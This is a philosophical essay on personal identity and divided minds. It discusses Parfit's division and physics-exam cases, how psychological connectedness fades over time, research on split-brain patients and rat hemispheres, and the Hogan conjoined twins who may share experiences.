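Parfit allows that U can make a small difference. If the patient most wants to write a certain book, both men will want to write it, and there would be no point in both doing so. The woman he loves could not give each of them her undivided attention. But if he has always wanted to be both a novelist and a philosopher, each man could take up one career and be proud of the other's success. Division is less useful to somebody torn between a duty and a temptation, because both men would inherit the temptation. Division wouldn't let a criminal escape responsibility either, as Wiggins pointed out, though it's unclear whether each man should serve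 all or half of a twenty-year sentence.

Dorr (2006), in *Questions on Parfit, chapters 12 and 13*, asks whether a sea captain could reasonably care a lot about keeping the same ship. Everyone agrees that a ship consists only of its parts and their arrangement. If the captain's concern is still reasonable, showing that personal identity consists only of physical and psychological facts doesn't show that we are wrong to care about it. This seems right, so Parfit's case rests mainly on comparing one successful transplant with two, which is persuasive without any general theory of persons.

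| Answer | When the second person begins | Who the patient turns out to be |
|---|---|---|
| Two people shared the earlier stages | before the division, at the start of the patient's life | there were two people, and each survives |
| No branching | at the division, when two new people replace the patient | nobody |
| Closest continuer | at the division | the man who continues him more closely, or nobody if they tie |
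| Souls | presumably at the division, with a new soul | one man, the other or neither, and nobody can find out which |
| Animalism | at no time fixed by the mind, since both brothers already existed | nobody, because he dies with his body |
| Identity isn't what matters | at the division, on the best description | nobody, but he has what matters twice over |

### If the division is slow

Most of these dates assume that the division happens at a particular moment. Suppose instead that it takes a year. In January, surgeons give each half of the patient's brain its own body but leave the halves fully connected, so he controls two bodies much as he used to control two hands. They then cut the connections a few at a time. By December, two men are living separate lives. Does the patient still exist in June?

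Parfit would say that this question may be empty. In *Divided Minds and the Nature of Persons*, he imagines a range of operations that replace anything from 1 percent to all of your cells with exact duplicates. If the question of whether you survive always has a yes-or-no answer, there must be a critical percentage at which replacing a few more cells makes the difference between you and a replica. Parfit finds this very hard to believe. Nobody could ever discover the percentage, because the person who woke up would always believe he was you. He concludes that in the middle of the range, "it's you" and "it's a replica" describe the same outcome in different words. He compares this to a club that stops meeting, and some people who form a club with the same name and rules years later. We could know everything that happened without deciding whether it was the same club.

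In the same way, we could know in June exactly which signals still passed between the two halves and what each remembered and wanted. If there is no separate soul, there may be nothing more to find out about whether the patient is still there. The no-branching rule then gives no exact date for his death. Lewis's two people would exist from the beginning, but they would have no exact date when they stopped sharing stages.

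Parfit says both that the patient in My Division is neither man and that the question of which man he is is empty. Dorr asks how an empty question can have a right answer. Parfit replies that a question can be empty in two ways. In the middle of the range of cell replacements, any answer would be arbitrary. In My Division, "neither" is the best description because it treats the two men alike and respects the logic of identity, but the other descriptions don't refer to different possible outcomes. This position is coherent, but it makes "neither" more a choice of description than a discovery about what happened to the patient.

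In *Experiences, Subjects, and Conceptual Schemes*, Parfit (1999) still held that such questions can be empty, but withdrew the stronger claim that we could describe reality fully without saying that people exist. Quassim Cassam had pointed out that we can't fully describe people's thoughts about themselves without mentioning those people. Parfit replied that the same is true of thoughts about an audio system, which is still only a set of components working together.

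Those who think that a person's existence is all or nothing aren't persuaded. In The Philosophers' Magazine, Swinburne says that we can at least understand a precise point at which one extra neuron makes you somebody else, whereas we can't understand being partly identical with someone. He also thinks it isn't strange for a tiny cause to have a huge effect. A butterfly's wings can lead to a hurricane, and one neuron's firing can set off many others.

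But hurricanes and bursts of firing can be observed, whereas the change Swinburne needs might make no difference to anything the patient said, did or remembered. Chaos theory shows that a sharp change is possible, which Parfit never denied, but it gives no examples of this kind and so doesn't make Swinburne's change any more believable.

Swinburne has a better argument about the boundaries of the unclear area. If it's neither true nor false that you survive with 45 to 55 percent of your brain, the range could as easily be 40 to 60, and any choice seems as arbitrary as a single cut-off. Parfit's defenders can answer that the unclear area has no exact edges either, and neither does baldness, which nobody considers all or nothing. Williams thought persons were different. *Problems of Philosophy Fall 2023* (Pomona College, 2023) recounts that he accepted that some shades are neither red nor orange,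 but asked how anyone could fear a future pain if it was indeterminate whether he would be there to feel it. Perhaps nobody could, but that may only show that our fears assume a definite answer.

Even if Parfit is right about persons, it doesn't follow that the number of subjects in June depends only on how we choose to describe the case. There seems to be a further question of whether anyone experiences what one body hears together with what the other sees.

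Anna could also have become two subjects and two people at different times. Suppose surgeons had moved her halves into separate bodies at eleven. If there were already two separate sets of experiences, the move wouldn't have added a subject. But Schechter counts a callosotomy patient as one person because two minds in one body can't tell themselves apart in the ordinary way, and separate bodies would remove that reason. By her reasoning, Anna could have become two minds at nine and two people only at eleven.

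## A mind divided for ten minutes: Parfit's physics exam

Parfit also describes a division that needs no second body and is over in ten minutes. He imagines sitting a physics exam with fifteen minutes left and one question to answer. He can see two ways of tackling it and doesn't know which is more likely to work. He is one of the few people whose hemispheres have the same abilities, and he has a device that can block the signals between them. He divides his mind by raising an eyebrow, and either half can then reunite it by lowering one. He decides to try one method in each half at the same time, then reunite his mind and write out the better answer.

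Anna's morning goes through the same stages, but her separation is unplanned. Because the candidate plans his, each half of his mind knows that the other exists and what it is doing.

### What each half notices

Neither half experiences the division. Each stream of consciousness seems to continue directly from the single stream before it, except that half of the visual field disappears, along with feeling in one arm and control over it. In what Parfit calls his right-handed stream, he remembers deciding that his right hand would do the longer calculation, and he begins it. He can see his left hand writing, so he knows that he is also working on the other calculation, but he isn't aware of doing so. To find out how it is going, he has to look, just as he would with the paper of the candidate at the next desk.

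Looking would be awkward, because the halves share one pair of eyes. If one half glanced at the other's page, the other's view would move too, even in the middle of a calculation. The half that finishes first also has to choose between interrupting the other and waiting. Parfit writes in a note that he would need to ask, "What am I to do now in this half of my mind?"

When the halves reunite, the candidate should expect to suddenly seem to remember working on two calculations, and not being aware of either one while working on the other. Parfit thinks we can imagine this, and that the memories would be accurate. He also thinks it very implausible that either calculation was unconscious, since both are on paper and the candidate remembers doing both.

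The memories are good evidence that both calculations were conscious, but not that they were conscious at the same time. On Bayne's switch model, a single stream of consciousness could have moved back and forth between the hemispheres. If people don't notice such switches, as Bayne supposes, the candidate would remember the two calculations just as if there had been two streams.

### One person, two or three?

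Perhaps the candidate stops existing when he raises his eyebrow, and two new people do one calculation each. The episode then involves three people, two of whom live for ten minutes and wrongly believe they are the candidate. The candidate would presumably have to come back into existence afterwards, as the gold watch does, on one view, after its month in pieces. He would then wrongly believe that he had had all of their thoughts. Parfit finds this hard to accept when the disunity is so brief and modest.

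Or perhaps the candidate does one calculation and a newcomer does the other. Each half might suspect this and take the other to be the newcomer. But the reunited candidate would seem to remember both suspicions, and would have no reason to think one was true and the other false. Parfit expects that after several divisions and reunions he would stop having these suspicions. Each half would just believe that he was also having thoughts of which that half was unaware.

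That leaves one person with two streams, which is the description Parfit prefers. He says that a person's mental history could be like a river, which sometimes has separate streams, rather than a canal with only one channel. In an earlier version of the story, in his 1971 article *Personal Identity*, the exam is in maths. He says there that we want to speak of one person because the mind is soon reunited and there is only one body.

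The candidate's memories support this description less than they seem to. We normally say that people remember only their own experiences, so calling these states memories assumes that one person did both calculations. Philosophers use the term "quasi-memory" to avoid this assumption. According to deRosset (2023), you quasi-remember an experience if you seem to remember it, somebody had it, and it caused your apparent memory in an appropriate way. The reunited candidate quasi-remembers both calculations on all three descriptions, so he can't use these apparent memories to determine which description is right.

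Losing the memories wouldn't show that somebody else had been at work either. Speaks sets the exam beside another of Parfit's examples, a real sleeping pill that leaves people awake for an hour but makes them forget the second half of it. Parfit once found a letter from himself under his razor that he had no memory of writing. If reunion wiped out everything the left-handed half had thought during the exam, its page of working would be like that letter. Most people would say that the candidate had done the calculation and forgotten it. (Whether a memory formed in one hemisphere reaches the other after reconnection is an empirical question, which experimenters have studied in rats.)

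It is also odd to rely on the mind being reunited *soon*. Suppose the device jams in the fifth minute and never works again. If there was one person at the desk in the third minute only because a reunion was coming, the jam changes how many people were there two minutes before it happened. Critics of Lewis object to a similar dependence on the future. It seems better to rely on the fact that in the third minute the halves still share nearly all their memories, beliefs and plans, whatever happens to the device later. On that view, a long division matters because it gives those memories, beliefs and plans time to diverge.

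Parfit himself thinks that "one person with a divided mind", "one person with two minds" and "two people sharing a body" all describe the same outcome, so the choice between them doesn't matter much. He argues for "one person" only when addressing opponents who think there must be a true answer, because he wants to use that answer against them. Dorr asks whether those opponents should accept it, and it isn't clear that they should. Someone who thinks each person has a soul can say that the number of people depends on the number of souls, and that a person who lives for ten minutes is still a person.

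### What a single owner can't explain

At a given moment, the right-handed stream might contain a step in the calculation, a touch of writer's cramp and the squeak of a neighbour's pen. Many philosophers would say that these experiences are united because one person is having them all. Parfit objects that if only one person is involved, that person is also having the experiences in the left-handed stream. On that explanation, both sets of experiences would belong to one stream, when they actually belong to two.

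Someone who believes that experiences have owners could say that each stream has its own. The two owners can't both be the candidate, because they are different from each other, and it's unlikely that only one is, because the streams are so similar. That leaves a person and two subjects of experience that aren't people. A cat is a subject of this kind too, but it is strange to find them inside a person's life, and Parfit asks what kind of thing they could be. If the candidate is a soul, they can't be souls in the same sense. Parfit considers a "Sub-Ego", a purely mental thing that is only part of a person, and suggests that we don't have enough reason to believe that Sub-Egos exist.

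Parfit thinks there is a simpler explanation. One state of awareness covers the calculation, the cramp and the squeak, another covers everything in the left-handed stream, and no state covers both streams. He grants that this may only redescribe the unity of each stream, but he doesn't think that unity needs a deeper explanation. Just as one short-term memory can take in three strokes of a bell, one state of awareness can take in both the fourth stroke and some ravens flying past the bell tower.

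Defenders of a single owner have several replies. They could insist, as a believer in souls might, that the exam involves two people, so that each stream has its own person to unite it. They would then have to accept the short lives and mistaken beliefs that Parfit finds implausible.

They could also say that the case is impossible because persons can't be divided. Parfit answers that consciousness has already divided in callosotomy patients, and "what is a fact must be possible". This answer depends on his interpretation of the patients. Bayne denies that they have two streams of consciousness, so he doesn't have to accept that consciousness has divided in these patients.

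Dorr's questions suggest a more modest reply, which is that someone who believes in a separate self could accept Parfit's own account of unity. States of awareness could unite experiences into streams, while the self determined whose streams they were. The self would then explain less, but there would still be a fact about whether the man who hands in the paper is the man who sat down. Parfit says that giving up one of his opponents' main claims means giving up the rest. He has other arguments for that, but the exam doesn't establish it. The exam shows that if there is only one person, belonging to that person can't be what unites each stream. This leaves open whether a person is anything more than a body and a series of experiences.

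On the narrow definition, each stream has its own subject. Parfit's doubts don't apply to these subjects, because each is just a set of experiences, not an extra thing that unites them. For the same reason, saying that the experiences belong to one subject doesn't explain why they are united.

### From ten minutes to ten years

Suppose the jammed device keeps the candidate's hemispheres apart for ten years. In his 1971 article, Parfit says that if a mind stayed permanently divided and its halves grew apart, there would be less and less reason to speak of one person.

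The second condition matters more than the first. Two halves that share a body go to the same dinners and hear most of the same news. If they kept reacting in the same way, they might differ less after ten years apart than two halves separated for one afternoon, during which one read a letter that turned it against its family.

Psychological connectedness is a rough measure of this drift. Parfit calls it strong when at least half the normal daily number of direct links hold, and he suggests that there might be several thousand links between a person today and the same person yesterday. As an invented example, suppose the normal number is 10,000 and each half starts with 10,000 links to the candidate on the day of the exam. Each half then keeps 90 percent of its remaining links every year, independently of the other.

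After *n* years, each half has 0.9ⁿ of the original links. The share that both halves still have is 0.9ⁿ × 0.9ⁿ, or 0.81ⁿ.

| Years apart | Kept by each half | Kept by both halves | Kept by at least one half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 81.0% | 99.0% |
| 3 | 72.9% | 53.1% | 92.7% |
| 4 | 65.6% | 43.0% | 88.2% |
| 6 | 53.1% | 28.2% | 78.0% |
| 7 | 47.8% | 22.9% | 72.8% |
| 10 | 34.9% | 12.2% | 57.6% |

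After four years, the two halves have less than 50% of the original links in common, although each still has nearly two thirds of them. After seven years, each has less than 50%. At the same rate, each half would lose about a fiftieth of one link out of its 10,000 during ten minutes apart. This is a good reason to treat the exam differently from a ten-year division, and Anna's three hours are much closer to the exam.

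Neither half becomes a new person when, after seven years, it has fewer than half of its links to the candidate left. An undivided person who lost links at the same rate would have just as few by then, and we would say that she had changed and forgotten a lot. Each half is still psychologically continuous with the candidate, because each of its days is strongly connected to the next. Parfit (1973) compares continuity to being related, which is not a matter of degree, and connectedness to being closely related. After ten years, both halves are still relatives of the candidate, but rather distant ones. Only the share of links that both halves keep falls faster because of the division, and it measures how much of their past they still have in common.

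The last column matters for reunion. If the halves rejoined after ten years and lost nothing, the resulting person would have 57.6 percent of the original links. By the same standard, he would be strongly connected to the candidate even though neither half was. (If they rejoined after twelve years, the figure would be 48.5 percent, and he would not be strongly connected.) He would also inherit two sets of plans formed over ten years, which might conflict, as they might if two separate people fused.

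The four-year figure depends on the halves losing links independently. If they always lost the same links, the share common to both would equal the share kept by each, and it would take seven years to fall below half. For halves in one body, the time would probably be between four and seven years, since an old photograph would remind both of the same holiday.

### Why half?

Parfit says that because connectedness comes in degrees, we can't plausibly define precisely how much is enough. He proposes half as a figure that would certainly be enough, but no fact makes half the right threshold. If the threshold were 60 percent, each half of the mind would fall below it after five years and the common share after three. If it were 40 percent, they would fall below it after nine years and five years, respectively.

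The number of links is just as uncertain as the threshold. Remembering a week in Wales could count as one link or several hundred. In a note on his definition, Parfit admits that there are many ways to count, and says that connections that differ from person to person should have more weight. All English speakers have a vast number of memories of how to speak English, and these do little to connect anyone with their own past in particular. If most of the candidate's 10,000 links were of this kind, both halves could keep nearly all of them while losing everything that made him distinctive.

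The measure also leaves out anything new. Two halves could each remember the day of the exam perfectly but now want to live in different countries. A count of old links would show no drift between them, but they would find it very hard to keep sharing a body.

Finally, we can't tell from connectedness how many subjects there are at a given moment. If the two streams are separate, there are two subjects on the narrow definition from the first minute of the exam, when each half has almost all of the candidate's links, and there are still two after ten years. The drift changes how reasonable it is to call the halves one person.

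### Driving with the radio on

The nearest thing to the exam in healthy people may be driving while listening to the radio. In *Functional split brain in a driving/listening paradigm*, Sasai, Boly and colleagues (2016) used functional MRI to scan 13 experienced drivers, all men aged 22 to 34, in a driving simulator. The drivers sometimes listened to a GPS voice giving them directions and sometimes to a radio show unrelated to the driving. According to a review, *Neural Correlates of Simulated Driving While Performing a Secondary Task*, they had to stay as close as possible to the centre line of the track.

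Driving and listening activated different networks in the brain. Activity in the two networks was less closely linked during the radio show than with the GPS voice. When the researchers treated the networks as one system instead of two independent ones, they could predict the networks' activity much better with the GPS voice, but no better with the radio show. UW-Madison's *Your brain while driving*, a press release about the study, adds that the networks were more integrated when the men were doing nothing than when they were performing the tasks.

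The men drove about equally well in both conditions, but each man's ability to switch between high and low integration predicted how well he drove across both.

Giulio Tononi, who led the research, saw three possible explanations. There may be one stream of consciousness, with most of the attention going to the radio. The driving may be unconscious. Or one stream may have split into two in the same brain. The researchers said only that their results were "at least compatible with" a split. Even this conclusion assumes that integrated information is essential to consciousness, which is the basis of Tononi's own theory.

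The idea that the driving is unconscious has a long history in philosophy. *How to Analyze (Intentional) Consciousness in Terms of Meta-Belief and Temporal Awareness* (Beyer, 2018) repeats David Armstrong's example of a man who "comes to" after hours at the wheel and realises he hasn't been paying attention to his driving. He must have perceived the road, or he would have crashed. But a driver who arrives home with no memory of the journey may have been conscious of the road all along, just as Parfit was presumably conscious when he wrote the letter he later found under his razor.

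In *Do We All Have Split Brains?*, Neuroskeptic (2016) points out that the driving network may not be what produces the conscious experience of driving. Some other region, such as the prefrontal cortex, might combine the output of the two networks. If so, the networks could be independent while the driver's consciousness stayed unified.

The independence of the networks may also not be surprising. Spoken directions like "turn left" have to affect the steering, but the news doesn't, so the networks had little to exchange during the radio show. In *Singularity and consciousness*, De Haan and colleagues (2021) treat the study as an example of contents that are not integrated, which they distinguish from the question of how many first-person perspectives there are. Mary, the driver who felt the warm steering wheel while hearing "Goodnight Irene", had two unrelated experiences together.

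The drivers also kept all their connections. In the exam, neither half can access the other's thoughts until one of them lowers an eyebrow. If the car in front brakes suddenly, a driver absorbed in the radio will probably lose track of the news straight away.

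## Rats with one hemisphere switched off and restored

Researchers can switch off one hemisphere of a rat's brain, teach the other a task, and then let both recover with every connection intact. This is close to Parfit's exam, which requires a device that doesn't exist, one that can block the signals between a person's hemispheres and then let them through again. Parfit expected his candidate to remember both calculations as soon as his mind was reunited, but the rats' memories mostly stayed in the hemisphere that had formed them until something made the animals retrieve them.

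Jan Bureš and Olga Burešová, married physiologists in Prague, developed the method in the 1950s. It relies on spreading depression, a wave of suppressed neural activity that crosses the cortex at about three millimetres a minute. In *The History of Neuroscience in Autobiography*, Bureš credits Burešová with the idea of using the wave to disable the cortex at a chosen stage of learning or recall. The experimenter makes a hole four millimetres wide in the skull over one hemisphere and lays filter paper soaked in potassium chloride on the membrane beneath. A 1 percent solution usually triggers a single wave, while a 25 percent solution triggers a series that keeps the cortex on that side quiet for two to three hours.

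Bureš had visited Sperry's laboratory, and the couple wanted to repeat and extend his split-brain work in a reversible form.

### The memory stays where it formed

*Mechanisms of Interhemispheric Transfer of Visual Information in Rats* (Burešová and Bureš, 1973) describes a task with two doors. The door with vertical stripes led to safety, and the door with horizontal stripes was locked. Five seconds after the start box opened, the rat's feet were shocked until it went through the correct door. The doors changed places at random, and training went on until the rat chose correctly in nine trials out of ten.

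Most of the nerve fibres from a rat's eye cross to the opposite hemisphere, so covering one eye largely limits vision to one side of the brain. Suppose researchers cover a rat's left eye, silence its right hemisphere, and teach it the task, so that it learns with its left hemisphere. After the right hemisphere recovers and signals can pass between the two sides again, they cover the right eye, silence the left hemisphere, and teach the rat the same task. It learns no faster than a rat that has never seen the doors.

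Researchers call any reduction in the number of trials an animal needs to learn a task "savings". Burešová and Bureš report no savings on the untrained side for difficult visual tasks, for habits such as pressing a lever, or for conditioned movements. They conclude that a memory's location depends on which parts of the brain were working during learning, and that an unused memory stays where it formed.

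### What makes it cross

In 1961, Russell and Ochs reported in *Science* that one rewarded response, made while both hemispheres were working, was enough to transfer a habit to the untrained side. With the striped doors, transfer took more practice and depended on which eye the rat used.

The Prague researchers gave rats ten practice trials with neither hemisphere silenced. If a rat used its trained right eye, the signals went straight to the left hemisphere, which had already learned the task. The right hemisphere was not needed, and when tested alone afterwards, it showed almost no benefit from the practice. If the rat used its left eye, the signals went to the untrained right hemisphere, and the rat could use its memory of the task only if signals crossed to the left. After ten of these trials, the right hemisphere learned the task significantly faster than a beginner.

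In rats with a cut callosum, the same ten trials produced no transfer. So transfer requires both an intact callosum and trials that prompt it.

Nadel (1971), in *Interhemispheric transfer*, also found that ordinary practice helped only when it forced the use of the untrained side. But when he reversed the meaning of the two stimuli or used new ones, practice helped only through the trained eye. Burešová and Bureš suggest that a mismatch between what a rat sees and what it remembers prompts the brain to copy the memory to the other hemisphere. That doesn't explain well why new stimuli also help. Nadel thought this kind of benefit wasn't specific to the original lesson, so part of it may be something more general than the memory of that lesson.

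A rat can also transfer a memory without doing the task again. Ježek, Wesierska and Fenton (2002), in *Hippocampus-Dependent Retrieval and Hippocampus-Independent Extinction of Place Avoidance Navigation*, silenced one hemisphere in rats and taught them to escape shocks by running into one arm of a Y-shaped maze. Each rat trained until it got nine out of ten trials right, then did thirty more trials. The next day, some rats swam for 20 minutes in a covered bucket they couldn't escape. Two hours later, the researchers silenced the trained hemisphere and made the other arm the safe one. If the untrained hemisphere had acquired the old memory, the rat should make more errors while learning the new arm.

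| Group | Errors on day 1 | Errors on day 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One hemisphere silent on day 1, the other on day 2, no swim | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| The same, with a swim before the second lesson | 0.88 | 2.3 |
| Neither hemisphere ever silent, no swim | 2.2 | 5.5 |

Without the swim, the untrained hemisphere behaved like a beginner, even though it had been back in contact with the trained one since the previous day. With the swim, errors rose about two and a half times, much as they did in rats that had used their whole brain throughout. Rats that swam before their first lesson made only 0.4 errors, so tiredness or cold doesn't explain the increase.

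The rats presumably slept between the two lessons. Other researchers have found that the brains of sleeping rats replay patterns of activity from the day. Ježek's team point out that this replay can't be enough to transfer a memory, since the rats that didn't swim showed no transfer.

Ježek, Lee and colleagues (2010), in *Stress-Induced Out-of-Context Activation of Memory*, report that the swim had no such effect in 13 rats whose trained hemisphere was silent while they swam. It also failed in 21 rats that had an anaesthetic in both hippocampi, structures deep in each hemisphere that are important for some kinds of memory. Rats can learn and recall the maze without a working hippocampus, so it seems to be needed for bringing the memory up somewhere else. (The main swimming groups in the two papers each have 25 rats and nearly the same statistics, so they may be largely the same animals. But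 a separate group of 11 in the later paper showed the transfer too.)

The researchers infer that the rats recalled the maze while swimming in the bucket, though nobody observed this directly. They base the inference partly on the transfer and partly on results from rats whose hemispheres had both worked throughout. In those rats, an electroconvulsive shock a day after training did not affect their memories, but a shock immediately after a swim cancelled the strengthening that a swim otherwise produced. This would be expected if the swim had made a settled memory active and easy to disturb. It is less clear what about swimming did this.

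### Does the rat simply fail to recognise the task?

The psychologist Allen Schneider explained the missing savings differently. He proposed that the memory forms in the lower brain, on both sides, rather than in one hemisphere. But in his view, silencing half the cortex makes a rat neglect one side of its surroundings and gives it unusual sensations, and both become part of the situation it learns to respond to. When the experimenter silences the other half instead, the situation feels different and the rat doesn't recognise the task. Similarly, an animal that learns something while drugged can be unable to use it once the drug wears off.

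If Schneider was right, practice with both hemispheres working only helps the rat apply an old lesson in a new condition, and doesn't move a memory anywhere.

Schneider and Ebbesen (1967), in *Interhemispheric Transfer of Lever Pressing as Stimulus Generalization*, tested this on rats that had learned to press a lever with one hemisphere silent. The rats pressed only weakly when the researchers silenced the trained hemisphere instead. Some rats then got a single reward for pressing with both hemispheres working, as in Russell and Ochs's experiment, while others got it with the trained hemisphere still silent. Both groups pressed more afterwards. The increase tended to be larger in the second group, even though the trained hemisphere couldn't have been sending anything to the other one.

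This is a serious problem for the claim that one rewarded response transfers a memory. It is weaker evidence that the memory had been available all along, because a reward given while only the untrained hemisphere is working also begins to train that hemisphere. Lever pressing is easy, and the rats were already doing it a little. Measuring how much a single reward helps rats that have never learned to press the lever would help separate the two explanations.

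The best evidence against Schneider comes from the rats with a cut callosum. They had the same ten practice trials with the striped doors, using the same eye. If practice had worked by making the task familiar, or by teaching the untrained hemisphere directly, it should have helped these rats too, but it didn't.

Silencing the untrained hemisphere shortly after a practice trial disrupts the transfer, but silencing the trained one doesn't. This is also evidence against his view, since the result makes sense if a new memory is being consolidated on the untrained side.

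Burešová and Bureš also cite the difference between practice with the trained and untrained eyes, but that seems less decisive because the final test used the untrained eye, and practice with that eye would make the test more familiar. Their better argument comes from rats that learned with one eye while *both* hemispheres were working. When the researchers later silenced one hemisphere for the test, savings were 60 percent if the rat could use the hemisphere opposite the trained eye and only 20 percent if it had to use the other. Both tests put the rat in a state it hadn't learned in, so unfamiliarity alone shouldn't produce such a large difference. The change of eye doesn't explain it either, because rats with the whole brain working relearned the task through the other eye with 90 percent savings.

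A memory could also spread without crossing the callosum if the trained hemisphere steered the body to the correct door while the untrained one watched. The hemispheres of callosotomy patients may cue each other through behaviour in a similar way. To test this, the researchers trained rats for a long time with one eye open, then let them practise with both. The rats performed well, but the untrained hemisphere gained no usable memory. This is also some evidence against automatic merging, since rats normally have both eyes open.

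Schneider's account may still be partly right. Rats learned slowly to tell black from white through the few nerve fibres that don't cross, but the other eye and hemisphere shared some of the benefit. Burešová and Bureš think the lower brain stores simple memories like this when the cortex gets poor information. *Retrograde Amnesic Effects Of Unilateral Spreading Depression* concludes that silencing a hemisphere during a test interferes with stored memories and with the animal's response to familiar cues. For the striped doors, at least, confinement of the memory to one hemisphere explains the results much better than a failure to recognise the task.

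### Using a memory without copying it

A memory can stay in one hemisphere and still be available to the whole animal. When rats whose hemispheres had never been separated practised the striped-door task with one eye for five days, the memory in the hemisphere opposite that eye grew stronger and the fainter one in the other hemisphere disappeared. So lacking a second copy isn't a sign of a divided mind, and a reunited brain can work as one without two copies of every memory.

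Nadel and Burešová (1969), in *Interocular transfer in the hooded rat*, found that a rat looking through its untrained eye uses the memories in both hemispheres. Even with the callosum cut, rats can use a strong memory through the untrained eye, probably because signals cross through the smaller commissures. Burešová and Bureš infer that forming a new memory in the other hemisphere requires a better connection than consulting one already there.

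An experiment with swimming rats shows that, once both sides of the brain are working again, a rat can combine what each side learned separately. Fenton, Arolfo and colleagues (1995), in *Interhippocampal synthesis of lateralized place navigation engrams*, used an anaesthetic to silence one hippocampus at a time. The rats had to find a target in a pool in a dark room, where the only landmarks were a few dimly lit shapes. With one hippocampus silent, a rat learned to find the target from shapes A and B. Two hours later, with the other silent, it learned to find the same place from shapes C and D.

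On the fifth day, with both hippocampi working, some rats saw A together with C, a pair that neither hippocampus had learned. They found the target in about 7 seconds, compared with 6 seconds for rats that saw the familiar pair A and B, and 12 for rats that saw A with a new shape. The new shape might have distracted the rats as well as giving them less information about where the target was. Fenton and colleagues conclude that the combination is automatic.

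Yet the memories seem to have stayed where they were. In another experiment, rats learned a new place with one hippocampus blocked. When the researchers later blocked the hippocampus that had been active during learning, the rats took 11 seconds to reach the place, compared with 5 seconds with the other one blocked.

Reconnection can therefore let an animal use both sets of memories at once without copying either set to the other hemisphere. Parfit's candidate might well remember both calculations when he lowers his eyebrow. But if he divided his mind again the next day, each half might remember only its own calculation, unless he had thought about both in the meantime. Likewise, Anna can tell someone at lunch about the message and the dog, but her left hemisphere might no longer know about the dog if the signals stopped again at two o'clock.

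These experiments are only partly comparable to Anna's case. As in a Wada test, one side was silenced while the other learned. Even Fenton's rats used one hippocampus and then the other, never both independently at the same time. So the silenced side didn't recover with its own memories of the same period, or with plans that the other side might oppose. The closest thing to a conflict is a 1972 experiment by Goldowitz and others, which Ježek and colleagues describe. Each hemisphere started with a separate maze memory, and an unrelated stressful event could affect the relative strength of the two memories.

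Newer methods might get closer to the exam. Shipton, El-Gaby and colleagues used light to silence particular neurons in the left or right hippocampus of mice during memory tasks. In principle, researchers could instead use light to block signals in the fibres that cross between the hemispheres, leaving both sides awake, and then let the signals through again.

Even then, memory tests wouldn't settle how many subjects there had been, any more than test scores do for callosotomy patients.

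## Joining two minds: the Hogan twins and Parfit's fusion case

In the rats and in Anna's case, the returning signals connect two halves of one brain, whereas Krista and Tatiana Hogan each have their own brain. The twins were born in British Columbia in October 2006, joined at the head, and a thin band of tissue seems to run from one girl's thalamus to the other's. Doctors had never seen such a connection in living twins. If a working connection were enough to turn two minds into one, the twins should have one mind.

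### What the twins share

Vancouver Magazine's *What does the future hold for the Twins Who Share a Brain?* (2011) reports that Krista flinched when Tatiana had an injection eight hours after their birth. When the girls were two, their neurosurgeon covered Krista's eyes, glued electrodes to her scalp and flashed a strobe light at Tatiana. The electrodes picked up a strong response from the visual areas at the back of Krista's brain, and the test also worked with the girls' roles swapped. He didn't publish the results, so nobody else can check whether, for example, light got past the cover.

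In *Could Conjoined Twins Share a Mind?*, Dominus (2011) describes five days with the family when the girls were four. She tickled Tatiana's foot where Krista couldn't see it, and Krista said, "Now do me." She also saw a twin name a toy that only her sister could see. At other times the connection seemed to fail. Their neurologist put a red crayon in front of Tatiana and a purple one in front of Krista, and Tatiana said "blue" and Krista "red". When the neurologist handed Tatiana a stuffed turkey out of Krista's sight, Krista guessed "Robin?"

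The neurologist took the robin as evidence for a sensory connection. The neuroscientist David Carmel suggested instead that one twin might feel her sister's tiny movements and guess from them, much as the hemispheres of callosotomy patients may cue each other.

Most of the later evidence comes from the family and from two Canadian television documentaries, shown in 2014 and 2017.

| What they may share | What people report | Basis |
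|---|---|---|
| Touch | each can say where someone is touching her sister, with her own eyes covered | filmed |
| Sight | Tatiana sees through both of Krista's eyes, and Krista through one of Tatiana's | their mother |
| Taste | one twin objects to the taste of what the other is eating | family, journalists, film |
| Pain | both cry when one is hurt | filmed |
| Emotion | neither is happy or angry without the other | their mother |
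| Movement | both can move Krista's right arm and Tatiana's left leg | documentary, citing brain scans |
| Silent speech | they talk to each other in their heads | the twins themselves |
| Hearing and smell | no reports of sharing | – |

Nobody seems to have tested the silent speech properly. The philosopher Tom Cochrane suggests asking the twins to agree silently on a number between one and a thousand and then say it at the same moment. The silent speech may also have changed after a seizure when the twins were in Grade 3. Maclean's reports that their mother thought they still shared vision afterwards but that the silent exchanges came and went.

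No thorough first-hand scientific report on the twins had yet been published when Cochrane discussed them in *A case of shared consciousness* (2020), and Kang found no controlled studies in *Shared consciousness and asymmetry* (2022). None seems to have been published since, and no substantial new reports about the twins appeared in 2025 or 2026.

The philosophers Cochrane and Kang describe the same film clip differently. In Cochrane's account, Krista says "my sister has a headache", which suggests that Tatiana felt the pain first. In Kang's, Krista says that she herself has a headache, and Tatiana then says that her sister has one. Cochrane also writes that Tatiana enjoyed ketchup and Krista objected, while Dominus and Maclean's report the reverse. These may be slips, but which twin felt a pain first matters for working out whether it spreads from one to the other.

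The case for two minds is better than the case for any particular kind of sharing. The girls have different tastes and temperaments, and they sometimes fight, although hitting the other hurts both. One can sleep while the other is awake. (Vancouver Magazine had predicted that they would always wake together, because the thalamus governs wakefulness.)

Cochrane points out that none of this strictly proves the twins have separate sets of experiences. He puts more weight on differences in what each twin can do. If only Krista can move her own legs, presumably only Krista has the feeling of moving them. Someone could reply that one mind with two personalities is answering the questions, but he considers that far-fetched.

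### One pain or two?

Suppose somebody hurts Krista's arm and both girls feel it. On what Cochrane calls the sharing model, both girls have the same single pain, and each has it together with the sights on her own side. On the rival reading, there are two very similar pains. The signal may divide before either girl feels anything, or Krista may feel a pain that then causes a copy in Tatiana.

Hurley's objection to partial unity applies here too, since nobody could tell two matching pains from one shared pain by what the girls said or did. If one girl minded the pain less, that wouldn't prove there were two pains, because two people could react differently to the same one. Activity in the two brains could rise and fall together whether there was one process or two in step. In principle, a scientist could try to change the character of Krista's pain without changing Tatiana's, and success would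 show that there were two, but nobody can yet control a brain that finely.

Cochrane therefore argues from how brains work in general:

1. The brain has no single place where everything comes together to become conscious. Different features of an experience depend on different sites, and damaging or stimulating a site can remove or produce the feature.
2. Brains don't usually copy a feature from site to site, since that would be wasteful. So each feature of an experience has one location, where the brain processes it.
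3. Important stages in the processing of pain take place in the thalamus and before it.
4. For Tatiana to feel an injury to Krista's arm, she has to draw on those stages in Krista's brain.
5. So when both girls feel the pain, at least part of what they feel is one and the same.

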